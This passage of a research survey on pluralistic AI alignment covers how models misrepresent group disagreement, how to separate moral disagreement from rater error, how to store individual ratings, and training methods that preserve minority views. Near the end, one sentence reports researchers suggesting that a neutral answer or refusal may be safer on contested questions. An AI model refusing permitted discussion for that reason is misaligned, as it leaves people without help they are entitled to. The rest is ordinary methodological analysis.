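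|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A related problem occurs with real survey data. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) compared three ways of prompting four models to simulate survey respondents from different countries. The method that most often scored best on the usual distance measures also reduced the differences between countries the most, for every model and in both surveys.

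Reporting the distance for each group would reveal both problems, provided the groups are large enough.

### Personas and stereotypes

A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 34-year-old woman. Russo and colleagues tried two versions. One used the ages and genders that forum users had disclosed, and the other inferred users' age, gender and politics from where else on Reddit they commented. The average gaps were 0.29 and 0.27 respectively, larger than the OpenAI models' gaps with no persona.

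Personas can exaggerate the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues measured this with η² (eta-squared), the share of the variation in answers that a group label explains. Suppose again that 80% of eldest children and 40% of younger siblings accept Dana's refusal, with equal numbers of each. The label then explains about 17% of the variation. If all of a model's eldest-child personas accepted the refusal and only 20% of its younger-sibling personas did, overall acceptance would still be 60%, but the label would explain 67% of the variation.

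Some of the real results were about as extreme. Americans' political views explained about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. The exaggeration was usually much smaller, with medians of roughly 3 to 14 percentage points, excluding one test in which most of the model's output was unusable. Part of it probably arises because people with the same profile often disagree, while a model given that profile mostly gives the same answer each time. The more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, exaggerated at least as much as the small one.

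The personas were also poor at predicting individuals' answers. On the American survey, a table of the most common answer in each demographic group did at least as well as any of the models. On the international survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

Other studies found the opposite distortion. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), whose tests include self-driving-car dilemmas, reports that models often gave similar answers for groups that differ considerably among people. In the whistleblowing study, varying the persona's age, gender and student status made little difference. The direction of the error may depend on the trait, with models exaggerating political differences but changing their answers very little for age or gender, but these studies differ in too many ways to be sure. *Assessing the Reliability of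 Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites earlier work in which demographic prompts made model answers match human answers less closely for some groups.

### Value profiles drawn from human reasons

Russo and colleagues had far more success when they gave models values to apply instead of personas. They counted how often each of the 60 values appeared in people's explanations and adjusted these frequencies for each topic. For every human judgement on a dilemma, they sampled a short profile from the frequencies for its topic, such as three values with weights that add up to 1. The model then judged the dilemma according to that profile. The profiles contained no information about how people had voted on the dilemma itself.

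This reduced the average gap from 0.22 with the council to 0.08, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. The models' ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3% of mentions, and entropy rose from 0.46 to 0.52.

The improvement may be smaller than reported. The average gap of 0.08 is what a perfect match would produce, which is surprising for a method that uses only a dilemma's topic. For the most divided dilemmas, the reported gap is 0.05, but 32 random answers from a perfectly matched model would miss an even split by about 0.07 on average, even if the human share were known exactly. The researchers also compared several settings for how far topics could depart from the overall frequencies, and chose the one that gave the smallest gap on these same dilemmas. The other settings gave gaps of 0.12 to 0.18.

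A test on 300 new dilemmas from the forum is more believable, and the gap there fell from 0.24 to 0.11. Every setting also beat the council on the original set, so the method probably helps.

It is less clear why these profiles help. Any varied set of instructions might make a model's verdicts vary more. Profiles based on six broad moral categories, such as fairness and loyalty, brought no improvement, which suggests that variety alone is not enough. A more direct test of this explanation would draw profiles at random from the same 60 values, ignoring how often people mention them.

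Most users see one reply rather than a distribution, so the team also merged several profiles into a single explanation. A hundred people compared merged explanations with ordinary ones and rated the merged ones as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale). They preferred the merged version only 51.6% of the time. The team calls this preference significant, but a split that close over 500 choices could easily be due to chance.

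Profiles can also describe individual people. For *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a rater's answers and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the rater's other answers. On the four largest datasets, the descriptions kept over 70% of the predictive information in the original answers. They also predicted better than demographics on four of the five datasets with demographic data. The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where knowing a person's party helped a great deal. For DICES, the dataset of chatbot safety ratings, sorting raters into just two groups by their values preserved 60% of the useful information.

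Both kinds of profile depend on answers people have already given. For the question about Dana, a researcher could first check that the raters really disagree, then draw the profiles from the reasons they wrote in their own words.

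## Separating moral disagreement from error and ambiguity

When 40 of 100 people say that Dana may not refuse, some of them may have clicked the wrong button or pictured a different family. Before calling the split a moral disagreement, a researcher has to find out how much of it comes from different moral views.

### Five causes of a split

| Cause | How it could arise in Dana's case | Follow-up question |
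|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater who accepts the refusal clicks "not acceptable" | "You chose 'not acceptable'. Is that the answer you meant?" |
| Misread task | A rater reports what most people would say, not their own view | "In your own words, what did we ask you to judge?" |
| Missing facts | One rater assumes that the parents paid for Dana's degree, another that she paid for it herself | "Who did you think paid for Dana's degree? Would your answer change if it was someone else?" |
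| Ambiguous word | One rater takes "acceptable" to mean "within her rights", another "what a good sister would do" | "Did Dana do something wrong, or just less than she could have?" |
| Difference in values | One rater thinks that siblings owe each other an education if they can afford it, and another does not | "If we agreed on all the facts and on what 'acceptable' means, would you still give this answer? What does Dana owe him?" |

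The question about values should come last, because two people who seem to hold different values may agree once they know who paid for Dana's degree. If they still give opposite answers when they have the same facts and definition, that is good evidence of a moral difference. But the causes of disagreement can overlap. Someone who already thinks badly of people who refuse their families may be more likely to assume that Dana's parents paid for her degree.

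### What divides raters of chatbot replies

*Diverging Preferences*, a 2024 study of two datasets of chatbot ratings, shows that raters can disagree for many different reasons. Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs of replies from each dataset on which raters disagreed, and identified ten causes of disagreement in four classes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
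| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have more than one cause. Sorting the pairs took judgement, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6) when they classified 50 new pairs from each dataset.

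None of the ten causes is called a difference in values, though the refusals come closest. In one case, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply said there were none, and the other offered some. A rater who chooses between them is partly making a moral judgment, but the rating alone doesn't show whether they chose for moral reasons or because they liked the tone.

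Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect division among raters. Their results show that a confident score from a model is not evidence that people agree. One model, trained on combined ratings from HelpSteer2, scored the two replies in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed, and 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite replies. The researchers then tried to identify divided pairs by looking for small gaps between scores. Standard reward models did slightly worse than guessing, scoring 0.40 to 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Their scores did not distinguish unanimous preferences from narrow majorities. A language model acting as judge was no better. It named a winner in 74% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed.

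### Asking the same person again

A researcher can look for slips by asking each rater the same question again a few weeks later. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that repeated answers can reveal how much of a split is lasting, which a single round of anonymous yes-or-no answers cannot. Their result compares two rates:

D_diff − D_same = τ/2

D_diff is the chance that two different raters give opposite answers, and D_same is the chance that one rater gives opposite answers on two occasions. τ measures lasting differences between raters as the variance of their average answers, counting yes as +1 and no as −1.

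If a population's answers to a yes-or-no question split 60–40, two different people disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). How much of that disagreement is lasting depends on how often people contradict themselves when asked twice. If everyone is equally unsure and says yes with a 60% chance, they contradict themselves 48% of the time too, and none of the disagreement is lasting. If everyone has a fixed view and never misclicks, all of the disagreement is lasting. If everyone has a fixed view but 10% of answers are misclicks, people contradict themselves 18% of the time, and 30 of the 48 percentage points are lasting disagreement. With 100 people asked twice, the margin of error on that 18% is about 7.5 points, which is precise enough to rule out the 48% expected if everyone were equally unsure.

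The method assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on their first. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes the disagreement look more lasting than it is. The method also counts a consistent misreading as lasting disagreement, as Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who takes "acceptable" to mean "what a good sister would do" will probably read it that way both times.

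Raters can change their answers without making a mistake. A rater with conflicting priorities of the kind Flanigan and Si describe, such as loyalty to a brother and independence, might answer differently on different days. The researcher should ask anyone whose answer changed whether they made a mistake, changed their mind or found it hard to choose.

Repeating a question can't distinguish raters who answer carelessly from those who had no answer and were forced to pick one, but offering a "neither" option can. Saravanan and colleagues propose asking more questions when many people choose "neither", tailoring a model to individuals when lasting disagreement is high, and treating the remaining variation as noise. In their simulations, only repeated questions combined with a "neither" option reliably identified all three cases. They did not test this approach on real raters.

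### Checking the reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) looked for errors by asking raters to judge reasons as well as labels. In this non-moral task, four raters read 500 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, giving 1,933 reasons in all.

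At least a month later, the same four raters saw all the reasons, including their own, without the writers' names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had chosen it still accepted their own reason. They also recorded whether at least two of the other three raters accepted each reason.

These two tests can give opposite results. According to one text, a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and raters judged the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because "the context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", but rejected that reason in the second round. Two of the other three raters accepted it, so the label was an error by the rater's own standard but valid by their peers'.

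| | All answers | Accepted by their own writer | Accepted by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1,933 | 1,712 (88.6%) | 1,601 (82.8%) |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Checking the labels for errors removed some disagreement, but many items still had more than one valid label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report errors in 37.6% of items when raters judged their own work and 51.6% when their peers judged it. These figures seem to count every item with at least one rejected reason. Only 129 labels met the stricter definition of an error, so at most 26% of items contain one.

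A label's rarity was a poor guide to whether it was wrong. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few people had chosen them in an earlier project, which had collected 100 people's answers on the same items. Only 35 of the top 100 labels were errors. Ranking the labels by how many peers accepted the reasons for them put 47 errors in the top 100, and using GPT-4, a leading model at the time, put 46 there. Since about half the labels flagged by even the best method were not errors, a flagged label should prompt a follow-up question rather than be deleted.

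*VariErr* is also the test case in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, which reports that raters were much more likely to depart from the consensus on ambiguous items but somewhat less likely to reject their own answers on those items. Some pairs of raters also consistently accepted each other's reasons. They may have shared a legitimate way of reading the sentences, but shared training or the same careless shortcut would produce the same pattern. The paper recommends clarifying the items and instructions if most disagreement comes from particular items, and preserving raters' answers and collecting repeated ones if it comes from stable differences between raters.

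Peer review is riskier for moral questions. Suppose three random people from the 60–40 population review each reason about Dana, and they accept only reasons that support their own verdict. At least two reviewers would accept about 65% of the majority's reasons, but only 35% of the minority's. Removing the rest would shift the split from 60–40 to roughly 73–27, even though nobody had made a mistake.

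Reviewers should therefore judge whether a reason supports the answer it accompanies, even if they disagree with the reason. If someone chooses "not acceptable" and writes "adults should pay for their own education", the reason doesn't fit, and the researcher can ask whether they misclicked. "Siblings owe each other everything" does fit "not acceptable", even if every reviewer thinks it false. Raters should also recheck their answers before they see other people's reasons. Otherwise they may revise an answer because somebody persuaded them, and the record should show that as a change of mind, not an error.

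### Collecting more ratings or keeping the disagreement

If five raters split 3–2 over Dana, the public may be divided or the panel may be unrepresentative. *Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a model that distinguishes these two problems. It estimates the population's average preference and the spread of preferences in separate parts of its training, which is meant to keep one estimate from distorting the other. The usual approach is to train several models and use the differences between them as a single measure of uncertainty.

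The two estimates show whether an item needs more ratings to establish what people think or already has enough, in which case any remaining disagreement should be kept. For Dana, a 3–2 result calls for more raters, while a 60–40 result from 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points and is worth keeping as it is.

The evidence for the method is mostly artificial and preliminary. On synthetic data, where the right answers were known, the model ranked items by the uncertainty of their estimates substantially better than a standard model did. On divided items from HelpSteer3, the two estimates were less closely correlated than in the standard model. This shows that the model separated the estimates more, but not that either was correct. *HelpSteer3-Preference* covers general chatbot use, including science, coding and several languages, so the comparison didn't test the method on moral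 questions. In a small simulation that held back some raters' answers, the rule sent items in the expected direction.

The rule also can't show why people differ. If half the raters read "acceptable" one way and half the other, collecting more answers will confirm the split without explaining it. The researcher should clarify ambiguous words and supply missing facts before using the rule. Otherwise, the rule may treat a split caused by a badly worded question as a moral disagreement.

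### Predicting which arguments will divide raters

Knowing in advance which cases need more raters would save money. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict when raters would disagree about the values behind an argument. One argument was that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One rater linked it to universalism (concern for everyone), while another linked it to achievement and personal security.

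Models that predicted each rater's answers and then compared them scored 0.25 to 0.36 on F1, which combines the share of flagged arguments that were divisive with the share of divisive arguments that were flagged. Random guessing scored 0.51. Models trained directly to predict disagreement scored 0.65 to 0.80, but their advantage may be overstated because the researchers balanced the training data for these models with paraphrased examples, which they couldn't do for the others.

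The study used only four raters, all from Western backgrounds, and eight kinds of value. The raters judged which values an argument expressed, not whether it was right, so people could agree that Dana's defence appeals to independence and still disagree about her refusal. Homayounirad and colleagues accept that some of the disagreement may be noise. Their method could help a researcher choose which cases get the full set of follow-up questions, but it can't replace those questions.

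### Who decides what counts as an error

All these tests give power to the dataset's curator. A curator who dislikes the minority's view of Dana could call those raters careless and remove them. Filtering can also hide disagreement without bad intent. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out items with high disagreement as part of routine data cleaning, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them to study why people differed. Quality checks can also affect some groups more than others, as they did in DICES-350.

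The best protection is to write down the exclusion rules before seeing any answers. In Dana's case, a researcher could exclude an answer if the rater says it was a slip or can't say who asked whom for money. The rules should not let a curator exclude an answer because the verdict is rare or the reason seems unconvincing. If an unexpected kind of error turns up later, the researcher can add a rule but should report the results with and without it. Fixed rules also prevent a curator from presenting careless answers as a diversity of views.

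The excluded answers should stay in the record, each with the rule that removed it. Suppose 60 people said "acceptable" and 40 said "not acceptable", and the rules exclude two from the first group and eight from the second. The split becomes 58–32, or about 64% to 36%. Because the excluded answers are still in the record, anyone can check whether the eight misunderstood.

Exclusion rules written in advance can still be unfair. A comprehension check that asks whose money it is would exclude a rater who believes family income belongs to everyone in the family. The researcher might notice this by trying the check on a few people with different views of family before the study starts. If not, someone else can find the mistake later only if the excluded answers are available to read.

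## Storing disagreement and training models on it

Other people can check how a researcher handled the 100 answers about Dana only if the dataset keeps each answer separately. Such a dataset, called a disaggregated record, has one row per answer. Summaries such as the 60–40 split come from counting the rows, so anyone can recount the rows under a different rule.

### One row of the record

A row for one of the 40 people who said that Dana may not refuse could look like this.

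| Field | What it holds | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Item version | The exact story shown | Dana, version 3, told by an outsider, in English |
| Protocol | Form, order of options, instructions, date | Form 2, "acceptable" listed first, no AI use allowed, 14 May |
| Rater code | A random code that replaces the name | R-0417 |
| Verdict | The first answer given | Not acceptable |
| Strength | How much it matters and how sure the rater is | Matters 6 out of 7, sure 5 out of 7 |
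| Reasons | The rater's own words, then the boxes ticked | "She has the money. You don't send family to a bank." Ticked: family members should help one another |
| Conditions | Facts that would change the answer | Dana could refuse if she had already paid for his first degree |
| Later revisions | Each new answer, with its date and cause | 14 May, end of form: no change. 5 June, asked again: "it depends"; the rater had changed their mind |
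| Exclusion | The rule that removed the answer, if any | None |

When a rater revises a verdict, the row keeps the first verdict and adds the new one. Otherwise this rater's change of mind in June would look like a view they had always held. If the researcher later adds to the story that Dana's parents paid for her degree, the item gets a new version number, and anyone who pools answers to the two versions should say so. Blank fields also need an explanation, because the rater may have skipped the question or never seen it.

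Answers from language models fit the same format. The model's name and exact version replace the rater code, and the protocol field also records the temperature and whether reasoning was on.

A simpler format is already in use in Learning With Disagreements, a competition in which research teams build models for the same datasets of divided answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round. Each item in that round's files has a code, the text, the language, each rater's code and answer, the majority label, and the share of raters who gave each answer. Having both the individual answers and the summaries is convenient and lets readers check one against the other. But the format has no standard field for the instructions raters saw or for changes of mind.

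### Protecting the raters

A record of individual moral views can harm the people in it. An employer or relative who recognises the person behind the code R-0417 learns their views on family duty and, if the code appears elsewhere in the study, on abortion or religion.

Raters can still be identified after their names are removed. If the record gives each of 100 raters one of three age bands, two genders, four ethnic categories and three levels of education, there are 72 possible combinations. That is about 1.4 raters per combination, and many raters would be the only one with their combination. Free-text reasons can be even more revealing, such as a rater's comment that they refused to pay for their brother's law degree.

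The Learning With Disagreements files use rater codes and keep details such as age and gender in a separate file. Because the codes link the two files, separating them protects raters' privacy only if fewer people can open the second one. A researcher with Dana's data could publish the verdicts and the broad categories of reasons, and share the full rows only with people who agree not to identify anyone. The published version could also give each rater a new code for each case, so that nobody can assemble one person's views across cases. Even group totals can reveal individual answers, as when all ten members of a small group said "not acceptable".

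Raters should be able to withhold details about themselves. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) included an "I wish not to declare" option in every demographic question. If raters' answers may train a model, the researcher should also tell them so before they start, because a model of one rater can predict that person's opinion on questions they never agreed to answer.

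All these protections have drawbacks. Without a lasting code, nobody can ask a rater the same question again or train a model on that rater's pattern of answers. The researcher could keep the list linking codes to people until the repeat round is over and then destroy it, but after that raters can no longer withdraw their answers.

### How preference training loses the split

A complete record doesn't protect the minority view if the training method discards it. Take the earlier choice between reply A, which accepts the refusal, and reply B, which says that Dana should pay. As Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, set it out, a standard reward model learns its scores by minimising

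loss = −E[ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)]

Here r is a reply's score, σ is the logistic function, and E means the average over all recorded choices. Write p for the share of people who chose A, and d for the gap r_A − r_B. The loss for this pair is then

loss(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

Its slope is σ(d) − p, which is zero when σ(d) = p, that is, when d = ln(p/(1 − p)). For a 60–40 vote, this is the gap given earlier, ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

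Nothing about the voters enters this formula except p, which is why a lukewarm public and two opposed camps produce the same gap.

More is lost when developers use the scores to train the chatbot. In the usual formula, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, also use, the chatbot maximises its average reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If the original model gives A and B equally often, and q is the trained model's chance of giving A, the quantity to maximise is

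q r_A + (1 − q) r_B − λ[q ln(q/0.5) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.5)]

The bracket measures how far the trained model has moved from even odds, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives d = λ ln(q/(1 − q)), so the odds of A become

q/(1 − q) = e^(d/λ) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/λ)

Training therefore raises the odds in the vote to the power 1/λ. When the weight λ is 0.1, odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the chatbot gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

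| Penalty weight | Vote of 51–49 | Vote of 60–40 | Vote of 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A weight of 1 reproduces the vote, but it also reproduces raters' mistakes, because the weight applies to everything the chatbot learns. If 10% of raters overlook a factual error and prefer the reply that contains it, the chatbot would give that reply 10% of the time. Matching the vote also requires that the original model had no preference between the replies. If it gave A four times as often as B, the odds of A after training would be 4 × 1.5, or 6 to 1, and the chatbot would give A 86% of the time.

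### Soft labels

One alternative is to train on the shares. A soft label for Dana's case is 0.6 for "acceptable" and 0.4 for "not acceptable", and a model trained on it does best by predicting those shares. This is enough for a system meant to report how people would divide, but not for the chatbot above. Training the reward model on the soft label gives the same gap of 0.405 as training it on all 100 choices, and a small penalty weight then turns that gap into near-certainty.

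Padmakumar and colleagues tried to add information about disagreement to datasets that record only one choice per pair of replies. For each pair, they drew ten judgements from a language model, Llama 3 70B, and calculated a margin that is 1 if the ten agree and 0 if they split evenly. A 6–4 split gives 0.2. They then trained a reward model to score the two replies further apart when the margin was large. Three people estimated how many of ten users would prefer each reply in 150 test pairs. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The gain is modest, and the margins estimate disagreement from one model's judgements, so real votes would be a better source where they are available.

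A soft label also omits information that the full record contains. Like an average, it doesn't show how many people answered, so the number of raters should be stored with it. It also doesn't show whether the same people dissent from one case to the next. Suppose the 100 raters also split 60–40 over a daughter who won't take in her elderly father. The two minorities could be the same 40 people, who share a strict view of family duty, or they could have no members in common. Developers need that information if they want a chatbot to answer from a consistent moral outlook. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) make a related complaint in *Jury Learning*, that predicted shares don't show who disagrees or why.

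### A separate layer for each rater

Models can learn from raters individually if the record has rater codes. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained one model to predict each rater's answers as a separate task. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports that such methods predict the majority label about as well as ordinary models, and sometimes better, while capturing more of the variation between people.

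Ren and colleagues applied the idea to 35,108 tweets in which 23 trained raters had looked for five moral themes: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and purity. For each theme, a rater could mark the tweet as expressing a virtue, a vice or neither. A shared language model, BERT, turned each tweet into a list of numbers, and an extra layer adjusted the prediction for each rater. The simple version of this layer learned three numbers per rater, one for each possible answer, while the larger version learned 771, which let the adjustment vary with the tweet's content.

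The researchers scored predictions of individual answers with macro F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. BERT alone scored 62.6. Adding the simple layer raised the score to 66.8, and adding the larger one instead raised it to 72.8. Purity improved most, from 56.3 to 72.9.

Some of this gain is automatic, because a model that gives one answer per tweet must be wrong about at least one rater whenever raters disagree, and adding the rater's identity as an input removes that limit. The raters were also identifying themes in tweets rather than saying what they themselves thought was right. Still, the result is good evidence that these raters differed in stable ways, because random slips would not have helped the model predict their answers to new tweets.

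In Dana's case, the simple layer would start from a shared score and add a fixed amount for each rater. If the shared score favours "acceptable" by 0.4 and a strict rater's adjustment is −1, the predicted chance that this rater accepts the refusal is σ(−0.6), or 35%. Because the adjustment is the same in every case, this layer can't describe someone who is strict about siblings and lenient about parents. The larger layer could, but it requires learning 771 numbers about each person. The raters in this study labelled about 5,000 tweets each on average, and a dozen moral dilemmas per rater would be too few.

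### Predicting shares and predicting people

In the Learning With Disagreements competition, fifteen teams predicted the share of raters giving each answer (soft labels), what each rater would say, or both. Leonardelli and colleagues compared the results with a program that always gave the most common response in the training data. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

| Task | Raters | Error in shares: crude program | Best team | Error per rater: crude program | Best team |
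|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, scale of 1 to 6 | 872 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase, scale of −5 to 5 | 4 | 3.231 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.595 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The error in shares can't be compared across rows because the measures differ. For the two rating scales, it is how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the raters' answers, so predicting 5 when raters said 6 gives a smaller error than predicting 1. For irony, it is twice the total variation distance, so a model that predicted 80–20 when people split 60–40 would have an error of 0.4, which is close to the winning team's average.

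Predicting individual raters' answers was hardest in datasets with many raters. On irony, only the winning team clearly beat the crude program at this task. The large gains in the last two rows come from datasets in which the same four people judged every item and explained their answers, and the leading systems used those explanations. A researcher with 100 raters and a few answers from each will probably get results closer to those in the irony row.

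The three best teams overall predicted each rater's answers first and then added them up to get the shares. This is a practical reason to keep rater codes even if a project needs only the shares. A rater's earlier answers were generally more useful than their demographics. The winning team greatly improved its predictions by showing a language model examples of a rater's past answers, while demographic details had almost no effect. Another team, using a smaller model, did get better results from nationality and ethnicity.

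None of the four tasks involved moral judgment. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well any system would predict a new rater's answers.

### Jury learning

When a model predicts how individual raters would answer, someone has to decide whose predicted answers count. Gordon and colleagues make that choice explicit by having the user assemble a jury. A moderator filtering abusive comments might choose six women and six men, or reserve four of the twelve seats for members of the group that a comment attacks.

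Their system learned from 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Much like a film recommendation service, it predicts how a rater would score a new comment, using the comment's text, the rater's past ratings and the groups the rater belongs to. It then draws many juries that fit the moderator's description, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and reports the median jury's result. It also reports how the juries split, for example that 85% of them would call the comment toxic. Users can look up how each juror would have voted and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

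Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for this task. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original dataset's pool of raters. Using these juries changed 14% of the system's classifications. When predicting the jurors' ratings, the system was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

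Changing the jury changed 14% of the decisions, so the choice of jury matters, but that doesn't mean the new decisions were better. The jurors also never saw the comments, because a model predicted their votes. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.62 points on a five-point scale, which is enough to put many borderline votes on the wrong side of the cutoff, and for most raters it had only 20 ratings to learn from.

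The same method could be applied to Dana with the earlier figures, in which 80% of eldest children and 40% of younger siblings accept her refusal. On average, 60% of a jury of six eldest children and six younger siblings would accept it. With nine younger siblings and three eldest children, the expected vote is even, and with ten and two, the typical jury would say that she must pay. The raters' views are the same each time, so whoever picks the jury decides the outcome. Gordon and colleagues think that this power should be visible and deliberate, which seems right, since an ordinary classifier also reflects a particular mix of raters, but one that nobody chose. However, a moderator can also try different juries until one gives the result they want, so the record should include every jury tried.

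### Reward functions that vote like the raters

Jury learning produces a classification, while a chatbot has to write something. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward functions for the chatbot in place of one. They call a set of functions pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the share of functions that score the first reply higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In symbols, the predicted share is

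p̂(A over B) = Σ_j α_j 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]

where α_j is the weight of function j, the weights add up to 1, and the bracket counts as 1 if that function scores A higher and 0 if not. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true shares.

Five equally weighted functions reproduce the 60–40 vote on Dana's case if three favour accepting her refusal and two favour telling her to pay. A single function can favour only one option, so at best it predicts 100% where the true share is 60%, a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16.

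The requirement is harder to meet with more replies. Suppose a third reply suggests that Dana lend her brother the money. Suppose also that 60% of raters prefer "refuse" to "pay", 40% prefer "refuse" to "lend", and 20% prefer "pay" to "lend". These five functions match all three votes.

| Function | Ranking, best first | Refuse over pay | Refuse over lend | Pay over lend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse, lend, pay | Yes | Yes | No |
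| 2 | Refuse, lend, pay | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Lend, refuse, pay | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Lend, pay, refuse | No | No | No |
| 5 | Pay, lend, refuse | No | No | Yes |
| Share of yes | | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Developers then train a separate chatbot on each function. They can show users every chatbot's answer, let users choose a chatbot, or draw one at random for each conversation. Drawing at random avoids the problem in the derivation above. Suppose there are only two possible replies, three functions favour "refuse" and two favour the other reply, each function scores its favoured reply 0.405 higher, and the penalty weight is 0.1. Each chatbot then gives its favoured reply 98% of the time, and users get "refuse" in about 60% of conversations.

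The method needs only the vote shares, so it can work on a dataset that has no rater codes, which helps with privacy. But the functions may not correspond to anyone's real outlook. In the table, function 1 could rank the replies "refuse, pay, lend" and function 5 could rank them "lend, pay, refuse", and all three shares would stay the same. With that change, the number of functions that put "pay" first would drop from one in five to none, so a set of chatbots that gave only their top answers would never tell Dana to pay. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that votes on pairs can't show how many people put each reply first. Asking raters to rank all the replies would provide that information.

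They also prove that finding a perfectly matching set is computationally hard, even for a single question whose vote shares are all known, but that a small set can come close. In practice, they train one function on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, adjust the weights and repeat. On four datasets of chatbot replies and summaries, two to four functions usually predicted the votes better than the best possible single function, and the improvement levelled off at about six.

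This comparison favors the method more than it appears to. It counts only which reply a function scores higher, so a single function always predicts 0% or 100%. But a single reward model can represent a 60% vote share as a gap of 0.405 between the two replies' scores, and the study doesn't show that several functions would predict vote shares better. The advantage of having several functions comes later, when each is used to train a separate chatbot. The functions in each set did rank replies differently, but raters in two of the datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, often disagreed about length and format, so some of the functions may simply score long answers higher.

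They also show that developers can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much accuracy. This is meant to keep out extreme views, but it could also make the chatbot ignore a small moral minority. Whoever sets the threshold for removal decides how small a minority has to be for this to happen. Suppose 100 people split 90–10 on every question, with the same ten always dissenting. A function that represents those ten disagrees with 90% of the population's choices, while the majority's function disagrees with only 10%. A rule that removes any function with more than twice the lowest rate of disagreement would remove the minority's function. In a 60–40 population, the rates are 60% and 40%, so the same rule would keep both.

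For the most contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than any of this.

### Does keeping the ratings change the trained model?

Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement by training models on the same ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot replies about gender on a five-point scale, with about three raters per reply. Raters disagreed on 85% of the replies. The team then trained seven language models with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model, and measured the change in the toxicity of the models' answers, where a more negative number means a larger reduction.

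| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |
| All ratings kept, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings kept, yes or no | −0.198 |

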